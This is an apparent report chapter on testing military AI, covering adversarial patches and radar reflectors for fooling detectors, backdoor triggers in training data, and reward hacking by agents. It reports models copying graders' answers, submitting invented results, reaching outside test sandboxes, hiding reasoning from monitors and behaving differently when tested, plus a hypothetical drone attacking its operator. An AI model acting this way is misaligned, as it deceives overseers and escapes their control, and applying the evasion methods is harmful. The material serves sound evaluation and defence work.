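A printed patch looks different in every picture. From far away, several of its squares merge into one pixel, and from the side it looks narrower. Sun and shade alter its colours, and printers cannot reproduce some colours. To allow for this, the attacker searches for one pattern that works on average over many random versions of the scene, with the picture enlarged, rotated or brightened. Woo and Lee also penalised colours that printers cannot reproduce and, with a smoothness penalty, abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. In digital tests of strips laid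 around a car, their patterns cut the detector's scores by 33% without the smoothness penalty, 79% with a moderate one and 47% with a very strong one. The very strong penalty left the strips almost a single colour.

Digital tests can also rank attacks wrongly. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, compared a patch on a car's roof with strips around the car, first by pasting them into pictures and then by printing them and filming parked cars from above. The table gives the average drop in the detector's score.

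| | Pasted into pictures | Printed, grey car in sun | Printed, white car in sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the roof | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| Strips around the car | 81% | 57% | 25% |

The strips did better in the digital test and worse in the physical one. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch stays in place and in view. Their own digital tests gave the same ranking, but the physical results they report come from Du and colleagues, so the finding still rests on only one field test. Even the roof patch was unreliable. In a car park, a version computed for that scene cut the score of the white car in the sun by only 25%.

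A patch can lower a detector's score for a car without causing the detector to miss it. If the threshold is 0.5, the detector still reports a car whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.6. The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. Woo and Lee concluded that simulating weather while computing the patches made them weaker, and the fall in scores supports this. But in the same experiment, the patches computed with simulated weather reduced average precision further, to 4.1% for the roof patch, compared with 6.0% for the one computed without it.

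Testers also have to cover many viewpoints. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes tests in a driving simulator from eight heights and at every two degrees around the vehicle, or 1,440 views in all. Its real-world tests used printed patterns on 1:24 scale models. Photographing a real tank from 1,440 positions would take so long that the light would change during the shoot.

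The camera's distance matters as much as its angle. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to hide people from drones. In digital tests, their pattern hid the wearer from one detector 93% of the time, but only 59% of the time without the training step that varies the person's size in the picture. They also printed a shirt and trousers, filmed one wearer from a drone, and reported that the pattern still worked as pose and distance changed. This was a small test, with one outfit on one person, and their success rate includes any frames in which the detector would have missed the same person in plain clothes. They computed the pattern for cameras between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal, so it may not work against a drone directly overhead.

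*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds patterns from a fixed set of colours, much as armies design camouflage now, and presents them as a digital tool for probing detectors. It explicitly does not claim physical stealth, because showing that would require controlled studies of printing, colour, how clothing deforms and how people respond.

### Recent experiments on overhead and radar images

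In work funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, Fang and colleagues used generative AI to repaint cars in overhead images to fool a detector. One version copied each car's immediate surroundings, and the other copied something typical of the scene, such as grass beside a highway. The detector's average precision fell from 98.3% to 18.3% with the first version and 27.5% with the second. Repainting the cars without trying to fool the detector reduced it only to 92.4% and 77.2%, respectively, so most of the drop came from tailoring the repainting to fool the detector.

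For the physical test, the researchers projected the patterns onto 3D-printed models 18 centimetres long and photographed them with a phone in near darkness. The attack succeeded on all 15 images, nine of them overhead views. Projecting the unaltered pictures hardly changed the detector's confidence, so projection alone did not cause the failures. But the researchers counted an overhead car as detected only if its score exceeded 0.948, the threshold that gave the best F1 score on validation data. Some of the altered cars may have scored just under 0.55, and an army using a threshold of 0.5 might have detected them. The test shows that the patterns can still work after being projected and photographed, but not how often they would work on a painted vehicle outdoors.

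*ColorFD* (2026) describes a black-box attack on aircraft detection in overhead images. Without access to the model's internals, the attacker tries plain-coloured patches in different places and keeps those that lower the detector's score. With four patches on each aircraft, the YOLOv5u detector missed 79.6% of 407 aircraft, compared with 1.5% before the attack and about 3% with patches of random noise. The physical trial used coloured paper on four metal models, with the camera fixed in one position. The attack also requires many queries to the detector, which an enemy could make only with a captured copy or a good substitute.

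Radar requires different attacks because paint has little effect on the echoes. An attacker can instead place corner reflectors, metal plates set at right angles that return radar waves towards their source and appear as bright spots in the image. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated four 30-centimetre reflectors on and around military vehicles in the MSTAR images to attack a recogniser with 99.6% accuracy. Reflectors with computed positions and angles fooled it 69.1% of the time, even though the attacker did not know the radar's viewing direction. Randomly placed reflectors fooled it 7.4% of the time. With computed placement, the success rate was 40.7% for three reflectors and 82.2% for eight.

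These figures cannot be compared with a physical success rate because, according to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on an imaging radar. Results on MSTAR may also exaggerate the danger, because a network that has learned the dataset's background clutter, as Shaya's did, may be unusually easy to fool. The recogniser assigns every target to one of a fixed set of vehicle types, so a successful attack makes it misidentify a tank but does not hide the tank.

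In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) tried to hide ships from a detector by weakening their echoes in radar images. On 100 test images, the detector's average precision fell from 97.9% to 37.2%, the share of missed ships rose from 4% to 41%, and false detections rose from about one per 23 images to one per image. They propose a jammer could produce the same pattern by sending signals back to the radar, but they tested the attack only on digital images.

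### From a fooled model to a failed mission

An attack that fools a model may still fail against the whole system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems in cars commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attack has to succeed every time the system might detect it. The same would apply to the drone if its software kept following a tank after a single detection. Suppose a pattern hides the tank in 95% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden for 100 frames, or four seconds of video, would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real chance would be higher, but still far below 95%. A drone that required ten detections in a row before reporting a tank would be much easier to fool.

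Sometimes a system's response to an error makes the error worse. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a patterned umbrella that draws a camera-guided tracking drone towards the person holding it, until the drone crashes or is close enough to capture. The tests included commercial drones in flight, responding to their own camera images. A test on separate images would show only that the tracker had made a mistake, not where the drone went as a result.

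### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

An attacker who can reach the training data can poison it by adding or altering examples so that the model learns something useful to the attacker. The attacker may then not need to do much on the battlefield. The National Academies chapter identifies two opportunities for poisoning: the public datasets that developers combine with their own, and retraining after deployment, when the new data may come from places the enemy controls.

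Crude poisoning is fairly easy to detect. If someone relabels a third of the tanks as lorries, the model will do badly on an independent test set that the attacker could not reach. A backdoor is much harder to find, because the model fails only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker might add a few hundred pictures of tanks with a yellow square on the hull, all labelled "civilian vehicle". The model may learn to treat any vehicle with the square as civilian while still recognising ordinary tanks. No picture in the independent test set contains the square, so the score does not change. In a subtler version, the attacker alters the pictures but leaves every label correct, so people who check the labels find nothing wrong.

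Testers cannot try every trigger. A square of 8 × 8 black or white pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, about 18 billion billion, and a trigger could also be an ordinary object or a faint tint. The National Academies committee calls the task "intractable". Testers have three partial remedies:

- They can trace where each training picture came from, and check that no file has changed since its collection. This does not help if the enemy staged the original scene.
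- They can search for a trigger with the gradient methods described above, looking for the smallest patch that turns any vehicle into a "civilian vehicle". If that label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the model may have a backdoor. The search works best for small, fixed patches.
- They can plant a backdoor in a copy of the model and check whether the system's run-time monitor notices when it fails, as the National Academies committee recommends. But a monitor that watches for falling performance may not react if a single tank with a yellow square drives past.

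### GARD and SABER

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, has funded two programmes in this area. It announced one of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019, and the programme passed its results to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024. GARD's researchers developed defences and common ways to test them. They published Armory, a testbed for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real places. They also contributed to IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defences. Military testers can use these tools to run standard attacks without writing them from scratch and to compare results with other teams.

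The SABER program, which began in 2025, examines whole systems in conditions closer to those of war. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers usually test attacks in simulation or controlled physical settings, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational ones, so the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". The program aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

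DARPA's SABER programme lasts 24 months and has four stages, with repeated exercises in battlefield settings, according to *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Proposals were due in May 2025, so it should run into 2027. The systems under attack include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) requires the red team to consider several sensors together, and states that the team will receive different amounts of information about the systems to show how much an attacker's access matters.

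Most published experiments attack a single camera or radar, but a printed pattern that fools a colour camera may not hide a tank's hot engine from a thermal camera. DARPA's SABER programme could therefore produce better evidence than any of these experiments. Its public documents so far cover its aims, schedule and rules for bidders, but give no success rates.

### When the attack fails

A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness under the stated threat model. A failed attack proves much less, since the tester may have used a poor method or stopped too early. A mathematical guarantee, called certified robustness, can rule out every successful attack within a given limit on input changes, but testing can rule out only the attacks that somebody tried.

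Defences can also make an attack fail without making the model any safer. Suppose developers round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before passing the image to the model. A tiny change in a pixel now usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. The gradient-sign method then has no direction in which to change the pixels, and the model appears robust. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around the defence, replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation, computes a gradient from that and may well succeed.

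In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more, most of which their inventors had already tested against some kind of adaptive attack. They chose the thirteen partly for teaching purposes, so the sample may not be representative of all defences. But the inventors were experts who had tried to break their own work, and a contractor working to a delivery date has less reason to test its own system as hard.

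Testers can check an attack by allowing it unlimited changes to every pixel. If accuracy doesn't fall to almost zero, the attack is faulty. A white-box attack should also do at least as well as a black-box one, because the attacker has more information. Test reports should give the attack method, how much it could change the input and the number of steps, and say whether the attackers knew about the defence. A commander can use even a limited finding, such as "no successful attack in three weeks by a team with full access".

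### Smoke, decoys and jamming

The main objection to testing with adversarial examples is that an enemy has easier options. Smoke hides a tank from both the model and the crew watching the video, and the enemy needs no knowledge of the software to use it. An inflatable decoy can also fool both, and jamming can cut the drone's link. A computed patch may hide the tank only from the model, so the crew can still see the tank without a box around it, and the patch may stop working after the model is next retrained. On this view, testers should use their limited time on the tricks that soldiers already use, including ways to evade a camera that require no computation.

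Some of the published results support the objection. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a patch of random colours on the roof reduced average precision from 56% to 20%, and the computed patch reduced it to 6%. Most of that drop came from covering the roof, which a crew could do with a tarpaulin. By contrast, random reflectors rarely fooled the radar recogniser that Lemeire and colleagues attacked.

Testers can learn even from an attack that no enemy would use, because it exposes the fragile features on which a model depends. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *SRAW-Attack* that radar recognisers tend to rely too heavily on the background. The same reliance made Shaya's network less accurate in new settings, without any attacker. In the aircraft experiment, the most sensitive areas for all three detectors were mostly around the wings and the front and middle of the fuselage. Developers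 could follow up cheaply by covering those areas with nets, snow or shadow and testing again.

Adversarial tests are justified during development, when engineers can still change the training data. There is less reason to make them a large part of the final tests before a drone goes to war. The number included at that stage should depend on the enemy. An enemy that has captured several drones and employs machine-learning engineers warrants more of these tests than a militia with smoke grenades.

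## Testing for specification gaming and reward hacking

A system can fail without any enemy action if its developers trained it to raise a score that left out something they wanted. Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking is specification gaming by a trained system that raises its measured score without doing the intended task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early case in which a boat in a simulated race went in circles collecting bonus items and never finished.

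### How an agent learns the wrong task

A notional AI agent steers a small interceptor into hostile drones. Developers train it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which gives it one point for each hit registered. Because of a programming error, the simulated targets stop dodging whenever the interceptor flies below 50 metres.

At first the agent steers almost at random, and some of its runs happen to dip below 50 metres. Those runs score hits more often. After each batch, the training software adjusts the agent's parameters to make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely, so the next batch contains more dives and more hits. After enough batches, the agent dives routinely, even if it cannot recognise that the simulator has a fault.

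Ordinary testing can easily miss this. Testers might hold back starting positions and flight paths that the developers never saw, which would help detect memorised answers. But if they run these in the same simulator and count hits in the same way, the new targets also stop dodging and the agent hits 95% of them, so the test does not expose the faulty measure.

Developers can add to the problem when they try to speed up training. An agent rarely hits its target at first, so developers may give it small rewards for progress, such as getting closer. An interceptor could then collect rewards by circling a drone without hitting it. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, warn that this technique, called reward shaping, is prone to encourage unintended behaviour. They trained their own simulated fighter pilots on easy tasks first, then made the tasks harder in stages, which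 can avoid the need for the extra rewards.

### Scoring the outcome separately

Testers can use software that played no part in training to measure whether the system does what its users want. For the interceptor, a separate model could calculate whether each hit would disable the target, whether the defended building survived, and whether wreckage fell on friendly troops. If the training score keeps rising but these results do not improve, the agent is probably learning to raise its score without getting better at air defence.

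A good outcome still does not prove that the agent did the work. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, therefore gave language-model agents two scores. A program outside the agents' reach recomputed the right answers, and fixed rules searched the record of each run for exploits. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. It instead found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek's R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the script that would check its work, inferred that the script never opened the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented results. Recomputing the answers exposed the invented results but not the copying, which was detected only from the record of the run.

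### Closing a suspected loophole

Once testers suspect a flaw, they can repair it and run the same engagements again. For example, they could put the interceptor agent through the same 1,000 engagements before and after correcting how targets behave below 50 metres.

| | Hit after repair | Miss after repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit before repair | 590 | 360 | 950 |
| Miss before repair | 10 | 40 | 50 |
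| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

When the targets keep dodging, the agent's success rate falls from 95% to 60%, and 360 of the 950 original hits (38%) become misses. The 95% rate therefore did not measure how well the agent intercepts drones that behave as they should.

The gap alone does not prove that the agent learned to exploit the flaw, because any interceptor would do better against targets that stop dodging. Testers can check this by running conventional guidance software, which was not trained on the score, in both versions of the simulator. If the software's success rate falls only from 70% to 68%, the agent has learned to depend on the flaw. If it falls from 70% to 40%, the repair has made the task much harder for any interceptor. Testers should also try an unrelated change of similar size, such as a stronger wind, since a learned agent may do badly after any change.

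Other flaws may still be inflating the 60% figure, so it isn't a reliable measure of the agent's skill. But if the developers retrain the agent in the repaired simulator, it may reach 85% by methods that would work on a real drone.

Closing a loophole sometimes barely changes the success rate. Thaman restricted the agents' access to files, protected the scoring software and checked intermediate steps. Averaged over all models and tasks, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the task success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. The agents could apparently do most of the tasks properly but had sometimes taken a shortcut anyway. The success rate alone would not have revealed this, so a test report needs both figures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, also recommends that reports state the number of runs, how the testers decided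 what counted as an exploit, whether the agent could inspect the scoring code, and whether the behaviour persisted once the loophole was closed.

### Planted loopholes and impossible tasks

Testers can plant a harmless flaw in a test environment and count how often an agent uses it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with text-based games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave language models a mock file system alongside each game and hid loopholes in it, such as a file with the solution or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, the model could also find its opponent's instructions or a file for inserting text into what the opponent read. Software recorded every use of a loophole, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether a run looked suspicious.

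The count is exact, but its meaning depends on how Roth and colleagues define a hack. They include any reading of the hidden solution, even if the model opened the file during routine exploration and never used the answer. Their basic instructions gave only the rules of the game. A military tester would have to write down in advance which sources of information an agent may use. Otherwise, a test with a planted file would partly measure how well the agent guessed which sources were allowed.

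The interceptor needs a different version of this probe. A language-model agent can explore a file system during a single test, but the interceptor's controller mostly repeats what it learned in training and is unlikely to find a new loophole in one flight. Testers would need to plant the flaw in a copy of the simulator, train a fresh agent there and see whether the agent learns to exploit the flaw. This tests the training method and the developers' safeguards, not the finished agent. Testers must discard the fresh agent afterward, because training will have reinforced the habit they were looking for.

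An agent cannot succeed honestly at an impossible task, so any success is suspect. Thaman describes ImpossibleBench, an earlier coding benchmark, as using tests that a program can pass only by exploiting them. For the interceptor, testers could use a target that is already out of range and flying away faster than the interceptor can follow. If the simulator registers a hit, either the agent has found a flaw in the simulator or the testers have miscalculated the range. Such tasks show what an agent may do when it has no proper way to succeed, but they provide little evidence of how often it would take a shortcut when a proper way exists.

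These tests need a secure environment when the agent can run software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a cyber test, making it unsolvable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the model wrote and ran code on an external internet service to try to reach the institute's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. According to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests.

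### Inspecting trajectories and recording decisions

Reading an agent's trajectory, the whole sequence of its steps in one run, can reveal loopholes that no tester had thought of. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined o3, it began with runs that had unusually high scores (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Staff read those runs by hand and found hacking in three groups of tasks. They then read every run in those groups and found far more hacking, because many attempts had failed and earned no high score. For tasks that only recorded success or failure, METR had another model flag suspicious runs. Both methods produced many false alarms.

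Asking an agent what it did is not a reliable way to detect cheating, which AISI defines as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to take a shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. In Thaman's tests, 72% of exploits by models that write out their reasoning came with an explicit rationale, so a search of the reasoning would miss the other 28%. Thaman's rules for searching the models' actions did better. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had passed as clean found no missed exploits, but 50 runs are too few to rule out a miss rate of several per cent, which is as high as the exploit rates of many of the models.

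An interceptor produces no written reasoning, so its developers have to build in a way to record its decisions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is separate from the guidebook on AI-enabled systems, recommends "cognitive instrumentation" as one method for running tests. For the interceptor, this would mean recording where the agent estimated the target to be, which manoeuvres it compared and how it rated each of them.

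Such a record could expose the simulator flaw directly. Many reinforcement-learning methods train a second network to estimate the future score from each position. If that estimate jumped from 0.5 to 0.95 each time the interceptor passed below 50 metres, testers would have reason to investigate even before they saw a pattern in the hits. Developers often discard this network after training because the agent can fly without it, so testers would have to ask for it early.

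Recording an agent's decisions also makes better use of scarce tests. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) considers it impossible to test even a representative sample of the combinations of inputs, memory, missions and actions that an autonomous system may encounter. A decision log gives testers more information from each run than whether it ended in a hit or a miss. The log shows what the agent computed, but testers still have to work out whether an unusual manoeuvre is a good tactic or an exploit.

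### The AlphaDogfight trials

In 2020, DARPA held a contest to see whether AI agents could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams trained agents in a simulator developed by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Heron Systems' agent won the final in August and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. DeMay and colleagues, who helped to run the contest, attribute the agent's success against the other finalist largely to its accurate gun attacks from the front.

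According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), the agent flew straight at its opponents while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, pilots normally have to keep 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on. These rules also make some sense in combat, since a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

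In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander explains that pilots rarely develop the habit of taking head-on gun shots because they cannot practise them. Such a shot would probably miss anyway, because the pilot has about three seconds to aim, fire and avoid the other aircraft. The agent also had perfect information about its opponent, which no real sensor would supply. Even so, the commander was impressed by its aim and efficient flying, and counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by the human.

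Whether this was specification gaming depends on what DARPA wanted. If it wanted an agent that could win under the contest's rules, it got one. Training rules exist to keep crews alive in peacetime, and an air force might accept a greater risk of collision for an aircraft with nobody aboard. The research institute GTRI, which had entered a rival agent, treated the head-on shots as evidence of skill that the winner had learned on its own. But if DARPA wanted tactics for a crewed fighter, the score left out much of what matters to the crew.

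Testers could have measured how much the tactic depended on the simulation by rerunning the same fights with debris damage, position errors and a penalty for passing within 500 feet. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge the unrealistic information but report no such rerun, so the 5–0 score is weak evidence of how the agent would have fought in a real aircraft. DARPA later moved to real flight, and its *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) reports that AI agents flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, against a human pilot.

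### The "rogue drone" that nobody tested

The best-known military story of reward hacking describes events that did not happen. It comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) covered the conference for the society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, and Willison (2023) quotes the passage that spread. The passage describes a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites and a human gave or refused final permission. In this account, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it treated refusals as interference and attacked the operator.

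Hamilton soon said he had misspoken, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023). The story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces the correction, in which he says "We've never run that experiment" and adds that the outcome was plausible even without running it. He also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

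The story is therefore not evidence of how often such failures occur. It does illustrate the mechanism correctly, because when a score counts only destroyed sites, every refusal keeps the drone from earning points. But it omits that an agent learning by trial and error could learn to attack its operator only if the simulator contained an operator it could attack and doing so stopped the refusals. A tester could look for a milder and more likely version, in which the drone flies out of radio range before a refusal can arrive. Counting attacks made without valid permission separately from sites destroyed would catch both failures.

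### Rates in frontier models

Most of the published measurements come from civilian frontier models (language models at or near the leading edge). Several of the highest rates appear in Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. The table compares these rates with results from the two benchmarks already described.

| Source | What the models did | Rate of hacking |
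|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 13 models; four groups of computing tasks, ten examples of each, with six steps per task | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
| Roth and colleagues | 12 models; 21 games with planted loopholes, in series of three | 8.5% to 28.5% averaged over four kinds of loophole; mean 17.2% |
| Rogero, citing METR's 2025 tests | The same work under five different prompts | 70% to 95% |
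| Rogero, citing METR's early 2026 tests | Claude Opus 4.6; an early version of the MirrorCode tasks | About 80% of attempts |
| Rogero, citing the software company Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 Max; 731 runs on a coding benchmark | 63% of successes used a known solution |

Averaging these figures would be misleading because they measure different things. Cursor's 63% is a share of successful runs, METR's 80% is a share of all attempts, and Roth and colleagues count a series of three games as a hack if any of the games contains one. METR's high rates also come from tasks that happened to contain tempting loopholes. Hacking can be the usual behaviour in some settings, as it was in those tasks, and rare in others, such as those where Thaman measured rates of zero.

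A model's rate of reward hacking in one setting poorly predicts its rate in another. In the games, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the planted bug 28% of the time. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of series but the hidden solution in only 10%. Rates also rose when Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the loopholes, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's increase alone could be chance, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks. An army that tested an agent only on easy missions could therefore underestimate how often it would exploit loopholes in difficult ones.

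Instructions reduce reward hacking less than a commander might expect. In METR's 2025 comparison, the hacking rate was 80% with both the original prompt and "Please do not cheat", and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". The rate was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the designer probably intended. Rogero's table omits the number of runs, so the differences may be noise, but none of the prompts came close to stopping the behaviour. Roth and colleagues found a clearer drop when they explicitly forbade hacking, though not to zero.

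Training probably affects how often a model uses exploits. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an underlying model, which developers trained further by reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero and mainly on worked examples to make V3. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of Thaman's tests, and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the gap, because the two models differ in all of their later training.

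Reward hacking can also make measurements of a model's ability unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the runs in which the model cheated, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. An army in the same position would not know how much work it could delegate to its agent, even though it knew the agent had cheated.

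### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of its tests and never hacks in those, but hacks in 10% of the rest. Testers would measure a hacking rate of 2%, but the rate in service would be 10% if nothing there suggested a test.

Models can recognise tests in some detail. Rogero describes runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. METR likewise saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A planted loophole may be especially easy to recognise. GPT-5.4's count of zero for hidden solutions could mean that it does not look for leaked answers, or that a file of answers beside a word game looked like a trap.

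METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that more dangerous tendencies would also have been visible. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of misbehavior could therefore mean either that models are behaving better or that they are hiding it better. METR says outside testers cannot determine which is true just before release and need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

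Testers can make a clean result slightly more trustworthy in two ways. They can run the same task in an obviously artificial setting and a realistic one, and treat a higher rate of hacking in the realistic setting as a warning. They can also keep their planted loopholes and monitors out of training. Rogero reports that when developers include a monitor of the model's reasoning in the training score, the model can learn to hide its reasoning and keep hacking.

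The interceptor's small controller cannot recognise a test, so if the interceptor dives below 50 metres in the simulator, it will probably dive in the field too. There, the target will keep dodging and the interceptor will miss. A live trial would reveal that failure, whereas a language model that recognises the trial might behave well throughout it.

### Defence testing and the civilian evidence

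There is little public evidence that defence testers use these probes, though classified programmes may already test for reward hacking. The Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI excludes reinforcement learning, where the problem is most obvious. The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems has no section on reward hacking or specification gaming, but it has sections on recording internal decisions, varying simulated conditions automatically and searching for outliers, all of which testers could use to find reward hacking. It excludes decision aids that do not act physically, such as a language model that advises a commander. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has urged the Pentagon and other US bodies to add reward hacking to the tests in their upcoming guidance.

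There are good reasons to doubt that the civilian rates apply to weapons. Nearly all of them come from language models that can open files, run code and read the software that grades them, none of which an interceptor's controller can do. A supervised tank recogniser can learn a misleading shortcut from its training pictures, but it does not act to raise a score after training. The benchmarks also contain loopholes because their designers wanted to study them. Thaman removed most of the hacking with fairly simple restrictions, and a closed military network could have stricter ones.

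The argument for taking the findings seriously is that reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score, and military simulators, like any others, have bugs and omissions. Armed forces also use agents built on language models, for which the civilian evidence is much more direct. Thaman found that hacking rose sharply at the first step where agents could no longer check their own work. Military agents will often be in that position, because they will get no quick confirmation of what a strike hit or whether a report was true. The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites a study in which nearly 2% of real coding sessions contained severe cases of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work.

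The second argument is more convincing about whether to test, and the first about how to use the published numbers. An army has reason to expect some reward hacking from any agent trained on a score, but no reason to expect 13.9% or any other particular rate. It has to measure the rate in its own system, so its contract must give testers the training simulator and the exact scoring rules. Without them, testers would have to guess which flaws the agent could have learned to exploit.

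## Testing language models and AI agents for command and control

In command and control, a commander decides what forces should do, and a staff gathers reports, drafts plans and adjusts them as the situation changes. Much of this work is reading and writing, so armed forces are giving parts of it to language models, the technology behind chatbots, and to agents built on them.

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents do not select or strike targets on their own, and commanders make every decision. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but does not describe any tests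 in the announcement.

Keeping that promise will be difficult. GAO found that the Pentagon's AI office, which leads Agent Network, faces workforce problems in overseeing the responsible use of AI. Other parts of the department are deploying agents too. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence official from outside the programme calls tracking every agent's performance a major challenge and expects governing them all to be nearly impossible.

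Testers might, for example, have to examine an agent in a brigade headquarters that reads reports, queries databases on supplies and readiness, and proposes new tasks for the brigade's units. An officer approves or rejects each proposal. The agent never fires a weapon, but an officer who approves a bad proposal may leave soldiers exposed.

### What existing test methods take for granted

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods could support promises like the Pentagon's. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions that the methods make about the system under test, and argue that agents weaken all of them.

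| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | It combines its tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Known inputs | They can specify the inputs when they design the test | It chooses its own sources |
| Fixed connections | The connected databases and tools stay as tested | Its set of tools and helper agents grows after the test |
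| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | A small difference at one step changes all the later ones |
| Current evidence | Results hold until somebody declares a change | Its stored memory alters its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| Fixed objective | The goal stays as it was in the test design | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
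| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send each other free text that no specification covers |
| Supervision | An operator understands the system and can step in | It works faster than the operator can check |

An agent that reallocates units illustrates the problem with bounded behaviour. It could propose moving a maintenance unit between support areas, or moving the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one. Listing the units and databases in advance does not help much, because the danger comes from how the agent combines them.

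When an agent chooses its own inputs, it is hard to tell what caused a change in its performance. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of the ships and aircraft around it, and decides which sensors to query to fill the gaps. If testers jam one radar to measure the effect, the agent may also switch to other sources. If the picture then gets worse, testers need a record of every query to tell whether the jamming or the agent's choice of sources was responsible.

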